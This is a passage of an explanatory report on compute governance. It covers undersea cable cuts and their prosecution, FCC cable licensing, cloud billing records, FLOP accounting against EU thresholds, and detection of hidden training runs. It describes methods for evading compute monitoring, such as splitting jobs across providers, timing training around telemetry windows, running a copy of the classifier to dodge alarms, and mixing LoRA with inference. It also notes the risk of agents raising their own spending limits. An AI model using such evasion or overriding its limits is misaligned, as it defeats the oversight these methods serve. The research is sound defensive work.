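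Internet access suffered in parts of Asia and the Middle East, but Microsoft's cloud, Azure, stayed up. Microsoft rerouted its traffic and warned customers to expect longer delays on routes that had crossed the Middle East. Accounts differ on how long the delays lasted. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025) reports that the company was still warning of delays on the Sunday evening, while The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025) reports that Microsoft called the problems resolved that day.

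Early coverage of the Red Sea cable failures concentrated on Azure, apparently because Microsoft was the company that had published a notice. Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025), which used the network-monitoring firm's own measurements of delay between cloud regions, judged that Azure might have been one of the least affected clouds. It found spikes in delay between Amazon's region in Bahrain and other regions, but nothing at the time when Microsoft said the trouble started. A regulator who relied on companies' announcements could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which cloud had the bigger problem.

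Chatbot users can usually tolerate a longer route. A detour of 10,000 kilometres adds about a tenth of a second to a round trip, while a typical answer takes several seconds to generate. The delay would disrupt a voice conversation more. The larger danger is that several routes fail together, because cables that look independent on a network diagram may lie close together on the seabed.

### Prosecuting a ship that cuts a cable

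The oldest treaty on undersea cables is the Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables of 1884, which is still in force. It requires member states to punish anyone who breaks a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. It also lets warship officers examine a suspected ship's papers to establish its nationality. The courts of the country where the ship is registered (the flag state) normally try the case.

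The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), adopted in 1982, repeats much of the 1884 convention. Article 113 requires each state to make it an offence for its ships, or people under its jurisdiction, to damage a cable beneath the high seas deliberately or through culpable negligence. Under Article 114, a cable owner who damages someone else's cable while laying or repairing their own must pay for the repair. Under Article 115, a shipowner who sacrifices an anchor or net to avoid damaging a cable is entitled to compensation from the cable's owner, provided the crew took reasonable precautions beforehand. The United States belongs to the 1884 convention but has never joined UNCLOS.

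Both treaties leave much of the enforcement to flag states, which may have no interest in a distant cable. The Eagle S case tested whether the country that suffers the damage can prosecute instead. On 25 December 2024 the Eagle S, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres through Finland's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). An EEZ is an area outside a country's territorial waters where the country has rights over resources but not full sovereignty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) recounts that the ship damaged one cable, gave the Finnish authorities false information about its anchors, sailed on and damaged four more. The authorities then urged the crew to enter Finnish territorial waters and boarded the ship there.

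The Eagle S dispute depended on Article 97 of UNCLOS. Under that article, only the flag state or the accused person's own country may prosecute a ship's crew after a collision or other "incident of navigation" on the high seas. States adopted this kind of rule in response to the Lotus judgment of 1927, which let Turkey try a French officer over a collision. The charge in the Eagle S case did not allege that the officers damaged the cables on purpose. On 3 October 2025, the Helsinki District Court decided that it could not apply Finnish criminal law and dismissed the charge (*District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S*, 2025).

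The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed this on 27 August 2026. The CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, sets out the court's reasoning. The harm occurred in Finland, so under the territorial principle the alleged crime took place there. The Cook Islands also had jurisdiction, but Article 92, which puts ships on the high seas under their flag state's authority, did not exclude Finland's. Article 97 would have excluded it if the events had been an incident of navigation. The judges accepted that an anchor falling unexpectedly could be such an incident, but held that the events stopped being one when the crew, after the authorities had contacted them, gave false answers and dragged the anchor for more than three hours.

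When two states have jurisdiction, Article 59 calls for a fair solution that weighs the interests involved, and the court found that the extent of the damage favoured Finland. The main objection to the ruling is based on the 1956 drafting papers for an earlier treaty, which gave cable damage as an example of such an incident. The Court of Appeal did not think this changed the outcome. On its reading, a crew that loses an anchor by accident may still be answerable only to its flag state or home country, but a crew that carries on after a warning can be tried in the country it has harmed.

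The case went back to the District Court for a decision on the charges themselves. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* notes that the defendants could ask Finland's Supreme Court to hear an appeal. It also describes a prosecution as unlikely in practice, because all three officers have left the country and would probably not return.

A later case went further and led to prison sentences. On 31 December 2025 Finland seized the cargo ship Fitburg, which had dragged an anchor chain and part of an anchor for about 130 kilometres. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the anchor crossed nine telecoms and power cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two of the telecoms cables. On 5 November 2026 the District Court jailed the captain for three and a half years and the boatswain for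 two years and ten months. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) adds that they must together pay about €1.9 million in damages.

The District Court found that both men had acted intentionally. According to Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, it had jurisdiction because the crimes were deliberate and their effects appeared in Finland. The captain plans to appeal, so the question of jurisdiction may return to the higher courts. Travel bans kept both defendants in Finland for the trial, an advantage the country lacks in the Eagle S case.

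### American landing licences

A state has firmer authority over a cable where it comes ashore. The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a licence to land or operate a submarine cable between the United States and a foreign country. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues the licences. Many applications from applicants with foreign ownership go to Team Telecom, a committee led by the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, which reviews them for national security risks.

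The FCC began its first comprehensive revision of its submarine cable licensing rules in 25 years with an order in August 2025. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires applicants and licensees to certify that they have a cybersecurity and physical security plan. Applicants must also certify that the cable will not use anything on the Covered List, the FCC's register of equipment and services that it considers a security threat. The order dropped a report in which operators stated each cable's capacity, although other annual capacity reports remain. Most of the order took effect in November 2025, but some provisions were delayed. A July 2026 notice, cited in FCC (2026), announced when they would take effect.

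A further order, released on 30 June 2026, extends the system to companies that own or operate terminal equipment without owning the cable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FCC gives most of these companies a blanket licence without requiring them to apply individually. Companies controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia do not qualify. Licensees must report their capacity each year and keep a security plan.

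The order also bars cable licensees from using principal equipment made by companies under a foreign adversary's control. Licensees, their customers and their customers' customers may not lease capacity to a company on the Covered List if the deal would let that company install, own or manage terminal equipment on the cable. A licensee has no direct contract with companies further down the chain, so it will presumably need flow-down clauses, which oblige its customers to pass the duty on.

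An applicant that meets ten security standards can usually skip the Team Telecom review. The standards bar foreign adversaries from holding any stake, even one below 5%, and require the owner to report specified security incidents within 72 hours.

Only part of the order is in force. The FCC (2026) set 25 September 2026 as the effective date but delayed 16 of the order's amendments indefinitely. According to a separate FCC (2026) notice, the delayed rules need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget under the Paperwork Reduction Act, after which the FCC will announce a date. The FCC has also asked for comments on further conditions. INCOMPAS (2026), a telecoms trade association, objected that cable licensees should not have to police the companies that own terminal equipment. Penalties can be modest. Law360's *FCC Fines Undersea Cable Cos. For Expired Landing Licenses* reports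 that four companies that had renewed their licences late settled by agreeing to share a fine of $45,000.

### What a cable licence can control

The FCC's draft calls submarine cables critical infrastructure for AI and cites a letter from Anthropic. A landing licence can help keep a hostile company away from the equipment that handles AI traffic, which lowers the risk of spying and sabotage. The licence is much less useful for controlling what a particular developer does with its chips.

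The licence and its reports cover owners, equipment, locations and capacity. An annual capacity figure does not show whether a fibre carried films, bank transfers or answers from a chatbot. Thousands of customers share the cable, and most of their traffic is encrypted. Investigators would learn more from a network tap, which copies or records traffic, at the data centre, where they can tie the traffic to particular machines.

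Limiting capacity would not work either. A 10 Tbit/s connection could carry text at the rate assumed above to more than six billion people at once, so a restriction tight enough to affect a chatbot would first severely disrupt nearly everything else. A training run in one building may send almost nothing abroad until it ends. The developer can then export a finished model of a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, over a 100 Gbit/s link in 160 seconds, the same time as the exchange between sites, or over a 1 Gbit/s link in about four and a half hours.

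Revoking a cable's licence would cut off every customer on the cable, and the targeted developer could still reroute its traffic, as Microsoft did in the Red Sea. To stop one workload, a government needs to act through a company that can separate it from the others, usually the cloud operator.

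## How a cloud bill is made and what it records

A cloud operator can separate one customer's work from another's partly because it has to charge each of them. Its billing system links every rented server to an account and records how long the server is used.

Providers have traditionally used their own formats for this data. The FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (FOCUS, 2026) is an industry standard that gives cloud bills a common format. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers download their billing data in earlier versions of this format, so the standard's field names are a good guide to what a real bill contains.

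### From account to invoice

A bill takes shape in six steps, each of which adds fields to the record:

| Step | Main fields | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | BillingAccountId, SubAccountId | Who gets the invoice, and which account within the organisation ran the resource |
| Allocate a resource | ResourceId, AvailabilityZone | Which machine or service the customer received, and roughly where |
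| Meter its use | ChargePeriodStart, ChargePeriodEnd, ConsumedQuantity, ConsumedUnit | When the customer had it, and how much it used |
| Apply a price | ListCost, ContractedCost | The cost before and after negotiated discounts |
| Deduct credits and commitments | ChargeCategory, CommitmentDiscountId, CapacityReservationStatus | The type of charge, any prepaid discount, and whether reserved capacity was in use |
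| Issue an invoice | BilledCost, EffectiveCost, InvoiceId | The amount due, the cost of what the customer used, and the matching invoice |

The customer first opens a billing account, which can have many sub-accounts for different teams or projects. At AWS, the holder of an organisation's main account, called the management account, can see the costs of all its member accounts, while the holder of a member account can see only that account's costs. An investigator who obtained one team's bill could therefore miss most of a company's usage.

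When a customer requests a server, the provider allocates one and starts metering the time, so an idle accelerator costs as much as a busy one. AWS customers can choose whether each line of their billing data covers an hour, a day or a month. A monthly total of 720 server-hours could mean one server running for 30 days or 720 servers running for an hour each, and only hourly lines or separate resource identifiers would distinguish the two.

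The provider then applies a price. FOCUS has four cost fields because the same hour of usage can have four different costs. ListCost uses the public price and ContractedCost uses the customer's negotiated one. EffectiveCost spreads any advance payment over the usage it covers, while BilledCost is the amount on the invoice. AWS's *FOCUS 1.0 with Amazon columns* excludes the later shares of advance payments from BilledCost. If a developer paid in January for servers that it used in June, the June lines could show a BilledCost of zero. Quantities and effective costs are therefore more useful than billed costs for finding a training run.

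Credits, taxes and refunds appear as separate lines, and the provider may add corrections after the month ends. The invoice number links all these lines to the amount the customer owes.

Heim and colleagues report that providers keep records for as long as the law or their own business requires, under policies that vary with the sensitivity of the data. Providers also share some records with other companies, for instance to prevent fraud, and with governments that make an enforceable request. The customer's own copy may be less complete than the provider's. For example, if an AWS account moves to another organisation in the middle of a month, its holder can then download data only for the period since the move.

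### The price of 16,000 H100s for a month

Suppose that a developer rents 16,000 H100s for 30 days. That comes to

16,000 × 24 × 30 = 11.52 million accelerator-hours.

The chips come in 2,000 servers of eight, so a bill with one line per server per hour would have 1.44 million lines. Because AWS prices most of its H100s by the server, an investigator may need to multiply the quantity on the bill by eight to get accelerator-hours.

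At a round $2 an hour, the rental would cost about $23 million. Actual prices in 2026 were higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which gives more weight to larger deals. At its mid-October level of $2.74, the example costs about $32 million. Other 2026 prices give very different totals:

| Type of price | Per accelerator-hour | Cost of the example |
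|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March | $2.35 | $27 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October | $2.74 | $32 million |
| Median advertised price, October | $3.53 | $41 million |
| AWS short-term reservation in the US, August | $5.19 | $60 million |
| AWS short-term reservation, October | $5.97 | $69 million |

The contract price comes from *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 market participants and also arranges some rentals. The August reservation price is from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, and the October one is from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), as updated that month.

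These totals are illustrative, because a buyer might not be able to rent that many chips for such a short time. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for customers who wanted only 64. Large clusters usually go to AI developers on contracts of four or five years.

Prices vary so much that spending is a poor measure of use. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* points out that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity. Without the quantity field, an investigator who knew that a customer had spent $32 million on H100s could not tell whether it had bought 5.4 million hours at the AWS October price or 13.6 million at the contract price.

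The GPU-hour is also becoming a standard commercial unit. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, set October 2026 as the first listing date for futures on the rental price of the H100 chip. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, an average month's use of one chip. The parties settle in cash, so a trader can hold thousands of contracts without having access to any chips.

### Hours, tokens and reservations

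The 16,000-chip example assumes hourly billing, in which the provider records the type of accelerator, the number of servers and how long the customer had them. Those figures set an upper limit on the computing the customer could have done, so hourly records are the most useful kind for compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a customer's workloads used.

A company that buys access to a finished model usually pays by the token instead. Its bill records how much text went in and came out, and normally nothing about chips. SemiAnalysis paid about $5 per million tokens on average for its own staff's use of AI tools. At that price, $32 million would buy 6.4 trillion tokens, but the number of operations needed to process them could differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the size of the model. A token bill is therefore much better evidence of demand for a service than of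 the hardware used to provide it. The company that runs the model knows which chips it used, so an investigator could ask it for those records.

A reserved cluster produces a third kind of bill, in which the customer pays a fixed fee whether or not it uses the chips. AWS gives the example of a customer who reserved four eight-GPU servers for 48 hours in March 2025, or 192 server-hours. The customer paid a reservation fee of $6,041.09 in advance, then shut the servers down an hour early and used only 188 server-hours. The fee stayed the same, and only the $346.52 charge for a commercial operating system reflected the shorter time. With ordinary Linux, for which AWS charges nothing, the total would have been the same even if the customer had never started the servers.

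FOCUS deals with this by marking reserved capacity as used or unused. If the developer in the example had reserved all 11.52 million hours and started its servers five days late, the data should show 1.92 million unused accelerator-hours. But an investigator can conclude from "used" only that the customer took up the capacity, because a server can be switched on and doing almost nothing.

Fixed fees matter most for the largest developers. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, under which they often take clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts at a time. Many of these are bare-metal deals, and the invoice for one could show a single monthly charge for a cluster without listing the jobs that ran on it. Anyone who wanted to learn more would then need other technical records from the provider.

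### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues set out which customer data compute providers collect, and how easily a customer could falsify or disguise each kind:

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
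| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running well | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server data | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

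The most important finding here is that customers can falsify the identity details in the first row more easily than the hours in the second. They type in their own name and address, and can use a false identity or somebody else's card. The hours come from the provider's own systems, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it "highly difficult or impossible" to alter this technical data.

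The assessment draws on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, including AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud. Nobody tried to cheat the meters as part of the research, so the assessment is an informed judgement. It is plausible, though, because a provider would soon lose money if customers could change their own recorded hours.

A cloud bill can record hours accurately and still name the wrong customer. Someone can also split their use across accounts under three names, or across three companies, and nobody may think to add the records together. Splitting works better for inference than for a large training run, which needs one cluster. Bills are less reliable about identity than about hours, and a later section describes laws that address this by requiring identity checks.

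### Purpose, private hardware and resellers

Even a perfect bill would not show what the customer was doing. Film studios, drug companies and climate scientists also rent accelerators, and an hour costs the same whatever the chip computes. FOCUS lets customers attach tags to their resources, such as a project name, which companies use to divide costs between departments. Customers write many of these tags themselves, so an investigator could treat a tag reading "weather model" as a lead but not as proof.

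Companies that own their chips may have no cloud bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says governments could use billing records for monitoring now, but that the records' main weakness is incompleteness. Each provider records only the use of its own services, so the records leave out machines on a company's own premises, and no system adds up a customer's use across providers.

A related gap arises when cloud companies develop AI themselves. When Google allocates TPUs to DeepMind, it need not invoice an outside customer. Google may well meter the work, since any large company has to divide scarce chips between its teams, and FOCUS lists internal platforms among the systems that can produce billing data. But an internal record has no second party with an interest in disputing it. A team inside the company has less reason than a paying customer to check for overcharging, and it reports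 to the same management as the team that supplies the chips.

Resellers cause a different problem, because the invoice goes to them instead of the company using the machines. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers commonly sign large contracts with neoclouds and then resell the capacity to an AI lab. The neocloud gets a customer with an excellent credit rating, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. SemiAnalysis had also heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters. In either case, the owner may have precise records of hours under the name of a customer that isn't using the machines.

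If the lab then sells access to its model, the chain grows longer. The neocloud bills the hyperscaler for the cluster, the hyperscaler bills the lab, the lab bills a software company by the token, and the software company charges its users a monthly subscription. To connect a particular user with a particular chip, an investigator would need records from all four companies, possibly in several countries.

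FOCUS makes these chains partly visible because it can separately identify the company that provides a service, the one that hosts it and the one that sends the invoice. The data may be incomplete, however. AWS acknowledges that its FOCUS 1.0 export may omit the invoice issuer's name for certain charges. The standard also mainly helps buyers identify who is behind their suppliers. It is much less useful to a supplier trying to identify who is behind a buyer, which is what an investigator would usually want to know.

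### Which limits stop use

Billing systems also limit what customers can do, and the strictest limits apply before a resource starts. A quota caps how many servers an account can have at once, and the provider checks it when the customer asks for more. The Google software that failed worldwide in June 2025 performed this kind of check. A customer with a quota of 100 servers cannot start the 2,000 in the example, however much it is willing to pay, but it can keep its 100 running indefinitely.

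Payment in advance can stop use at a definite point. AWS charges the whole fee for a short-term reservation upfront. According to AWS, the servers begin to shut down 30 minutes before the reservation ends, and it terminates any still running at the end. A prepaid balance can also stop use if the provider refuses further requests once the money runs out, but not if the customer has agreed to automatic top-ups.

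Budget alerts are much weaker. The customer chooses an amount, and AWS sends a message when actual or forecast spending passes it, but the servers keep running. The message may also come late. AWS refreshes its billing data at least once a day, and its budget tool updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum, costs can go well past the budget before the alert arrives.

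In the 16,000-chip example, a 12-hour delay would allow another 192,000 accelerator-hours, worth about $526,000 at $2.74 each. A full day would cost over $1 million. A 12-hour delay is tolerable for oversight of a month-long training run, since it is less than 2% of the total. The provider also does not need to wait for the billing data, because its own control software has just allocated the 2,000 servers. The delay is more serious when someone uses stolen credentials to run hundreds of machines for one night.

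Budgets can trigger actions as well as send messages. On AWS, for example, a customer can set a rule that stops an account from starting anything new once spending reaches a threshold. The rule relies on the same delayed data, and does not by itself stop machines that are already running. A hard cap would have to end or refuse service at the limit. Providers have reason to be careful with such caps, because cutting off a hospital's database over an unpaid hour could do far more harm than the missed payment. A later section covers the further legal questions raised when a provider or government deliberately suspends service.

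### AI agents that can spend money

All these controls depend on somebody reading the alert or noticing the refusal. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, make that less likely because they can now buy services themselves. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, announced in April that an agent could open a Cloudflare account for its user, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and obtain the credentials to publish an application. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms, but the agent can do the rest without human involvement.

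The arrangement relies on the payments company Stripe, where the user already has an account. Stripe confirms the user's identity and gives Cloudflare a token for taking payment, so the agent never receives a card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider. Stripe has since added custom caps for each provider and a single view of spending across all of them.

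A cap of $100 would cover about 36 hours on one H100 at the October price, or about 20 million tokens at $5 per million. That is far too little to train a large model but enough to run a modest service for a while. The limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent that bought from ten providers could spend $1,000 a month under the default settings.

The resulting bills would lead back to the person who logged in to Stripe, if that person's identity was genuine. No field in the first table would show whether a human or an agent placed the order, or which AI model the agent was using. After an incident, investigators would need the agent's activity logs as well as the invoice.

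A company takes a bigger risk when it gives an agent credentials for its existing cloud account, where Stripe's cap does not apply. An agent can start many servers within minutes, while a budget alert may take half a day to arrive, so low quotas protect the company better than alerts. The company also has to keep the agent from raising its own limits, for example by letting only staff change quotas and budgets, with credentials the agent cannot use.

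## Working out the size and type of an AI workload from provider records

Compute accounting turns the accelerator-hours on a cloud bill into a number of operations. The formula is

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

The developer in the previous section rented 16,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, the total is

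989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 16,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The provider knows which chips it supplied, how many and for how long, and Nvidia publishes the peak speed. The utilisation is much harder to know, and it has a large effect on the result:

| Assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| 100% utilisation, the theoretical maximum | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 40%, with the servers started five days late | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
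| 24% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |

European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses a systemic risk. For the same cloud bill, the developer's estimated compute is above that threshold at 40% and below it at 20%. Both figures are realistic, and two of the training runs described earlier, Beam and EngGPT2, reported 21%.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula and call for estimates accurate to within 30%. An investigator who guessed a utilisation of 30% would meet that standard only if the true figure lay between 21% and 39%. In one worked example, the Commission assumed 50% utilisation for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, and estimated about 10²³ FLOP. At the 21% that EngGPT2 achieved on A100s, the estimate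 would be less than half as large.

### Replacing the guess

Developers can count operations from the size of the model and its training data, as in the rule of six, without assuming a utilisation. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this approach more precise, and Epoch AI prefers it when the details are available. It is harder to apply to models with complicated designs, as the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses. A cloud provider normally cannot see the model or the data, but it can check a declared total against the bill. If the developer declared 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the bill would imply a utilisation of only 12%, and the provider could ask what else the chips had been used for.

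Providers can estimate the size of a workload from the hardware allocated to it or from readings taken from the machines, which Heim and colleagues call "theoretical" and "empirical" estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, although Nvidia designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering. Power draw is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

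Some readings have misleading names. Nvidia's management software reports a percentage called "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time the chip was running anything. A chip can show 100% while running at 40% of its peak speed. A provider that used 100% instead of 40% in the formula would overstate the size of the example workload by a factor of 2.5.

The precision of the arithmetic causes another problem. An H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about twice its 16-bit speed, and both the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count operations the same way at any precision. A developer who switched to 8-bit training could therefore do up to twice as many operations in the same number of billed hours.

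Even an exact count of the compute used by the account would not show how much went into one model. The European Commission, for example, excludes failed experiments and safety evaluations from a model's total but includes the compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The account's total is an upper limit on the compute used there for any single model, but the developer may have done more of the work elsewhere.

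### Splitting a job between providers

Suppose the developer instead rents 8,000 H100s from each of two providers for the same 30 days. At 40% utilisation, each provider correctly records 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and neither sees the threshold crossed. The developer could also use all 16,000 chips at one provider for 15 days, then move the partly trained model to another provider for the remaining 15.

Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, partly to catch the second method. The 16,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days, so a provider could notice a customer working at that speed even if the customer left after 15 days. But splitting the chips equally between two providers halves the rate each one sees.

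### Provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a compute provisioning audit, a regular procedure for producing these totals. They designed it for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls on chips. BIS might, for example, let foreign cloud companies buy American chips only if they limit the compute they supply to certain customers.

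The provider collects its billing or usage records, the cluster allocation logs that list the machines it assigned to each customer, and any utilisation or power readings it has. It then applies the formula to each job. Without measured utilisation, it can combine the billed accelerator-hours with a default utilisation percentage, or work from power consumption. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the accelerator-hours it billed. Twice a year it reports the total FLOP per customer to BIS or an accredited auditor, with supporting records.

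If the job logs in the example covered only 9 million of the 11.52 million billed hours, the cross-check would expose the gap. The missing hours could be idle time or an unlisted job of up to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The cross-check is a good way to find mistakes, but a dishonest provider could alter both sets of records. An auditor could strengthen the check by also obtaining the customer's copies of the invoices.

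Avellar and Grunewald do not suggest a default utilisation, though the choice could decide whether a customer exceeds a limit. A regulator could set a high default and let customers submit measurements showing that the true figure was lower. Reporting is also slow enough that BIS might not learn until July about a run that ended in January, so the audit is better for checking past compliance than for stopping a run in progress.

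They rate the audit's maturity as "Novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it for export controls or in other verification systems. They rate its effectiveness as "Medium" because it would provide meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated actor could find ways around it. They also rate it "Relatively Invasive", so they suggest limiting it to customers in high-risk jurisdictions who use more than a set number of GPU-hours per quarter. These ratings are based on judgement rather than tests. The accredited auditors who might review the reports do not exist yet.

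### Adding up records from several providers

An audit of one provider would still miss a job split across several. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect that providers would need a platform for sharing information, like those banks use to detect fraud.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sets out how to search the combined records for "compute structuring". This means dividing or disguising a job to avoid regulation, much as people break up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. Under this scheme, providers would report large jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. A job would count as potential training if its total number of operations, its rate of operations or the speed of the links between its servers exceeded the threshold for that measure.

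The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit, or the pieces of a split job would go undetected. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations if the legal limit is 10²⁶. The central body would then add together a customer's consecutive jobs, and any simultaneous jobs that exchanged large amounts of data. Each half of the 16,000-chip run would be well above 10²⁴, and the combined total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵.

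Seferis and Fist argue from stated assumptions and did not test the method on providers' records. They assume, for example, that providers know who their customers are. If the developer rented through two apparently unrelated companies, the central body would see two customers with 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. It might still connect the two halves of the training run if they ran at the same time, because they would have to exchange data. Consecutive halves would be harder to connect because they need only one transfer of the partly trained model.

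Newer training methods make it harder to link the two halves of a split training run, even when they run at the same time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers can also delay the exchanges to make the pattern harder to recognise. For the trillion-parameter model in the section on fibre, one exchange every 38 minutes would average about 7 Gbit/s. A provider could easily notice that traffic on a cluster with almost no other outside traffic, but might overlook it on one that also served users.

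### Telling training from inference

Workload classification is an attempt to infer from outward signs whether a customer trained a model or ran one, because the number of operations does not show this.

Some signs come from the cluster as a whole. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between servers. Inference is less steady because its load follows users' demand, and it exchanges far more data over the internet than training does.

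Other signs come from the chips. As the rule of six implies, training uses roughly three times as much computation and energy as inference for the same number of tokens. But an inference job with three times as many tokens would use about the same energy, so a provider also has to look at how the chips' readings change over time. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current supplied to a chip and found that the clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, which applies corrections to the parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so power draw dips briefly each time.

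Heim and colleagues report an early result in which classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. The classifiers were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has server-level records of more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators. Separating training from inference is a different task. Researchers in this field had also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so their data were probably tidier than a commercial cloud's. Seferis and Fist add that public datasets do not represent the training of the most advanced models.

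*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested the distinction more directly, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, using about 117 GPU-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 in disguise, and 352 were inference. The rest were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Once a second, the researchers took nine readings from NVML, Nvidia's standard monitoring library: how busy the chip and its memory were, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving in and out. This did not measurably slow the job, whereas an earlier method that used a detailed profiling tool added at least 1,200% to the running time.

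In ordinary conditions, the classifier was correct 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier without any data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised jobs.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It learned to detect every disguise in its training data. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on disguises it had not been trained on, but was between 43% and 87% for the hardest group.

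In that group, the evader had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Another was to run the copy alongside the job and switch to other work whenever the copy became likely to raise an alarm. The most successful disguise mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a model by training a small set of added parameters.

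LoRA is a way to modify an existing model, so this weakness matters more for detecting someone who is adapting a dangerous model than for finding a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Large runs need many chips, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips. But the largest machines in the test had eight GPUs, so the result may not hold for a cluster of 16,000.

Disguising the type of workload also slows training, which raises the developer's bill. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on a single H200, which slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. If the highest figure applied to the 16,000-chip example, the job would need about 37.5 million accelerator-hours instead of 11.52 million. At $2.74 an hour, its cost would rise from $32 million to $103 million.

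The method also requires trustworthy readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer cannot control the software that manages the server. That is reasonable for an ordinary virtual machine, but a bare-metal customer runs all the software and could falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out, however, that sharing hardware between virtual machines hides low-level readings and makes it harder to attribute use to a customer. In both cases, a provider can still rely on its own allocation logs and network equipment. If the provider is the suspect, investigators need measurements that it does not control, which the next section covers.

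### False alarms

A classifier with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if the cases it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten are undeclared large training runs. With a 5% error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 500 of the other 9,990 jobs and catch nine or ten of the real cases. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct.

| Jobs checked | False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
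|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 3.06%, as in Rahman and Tajdari | 306 | 3% |
| The 200 largest | 5% | 9 or 10 | 50% |

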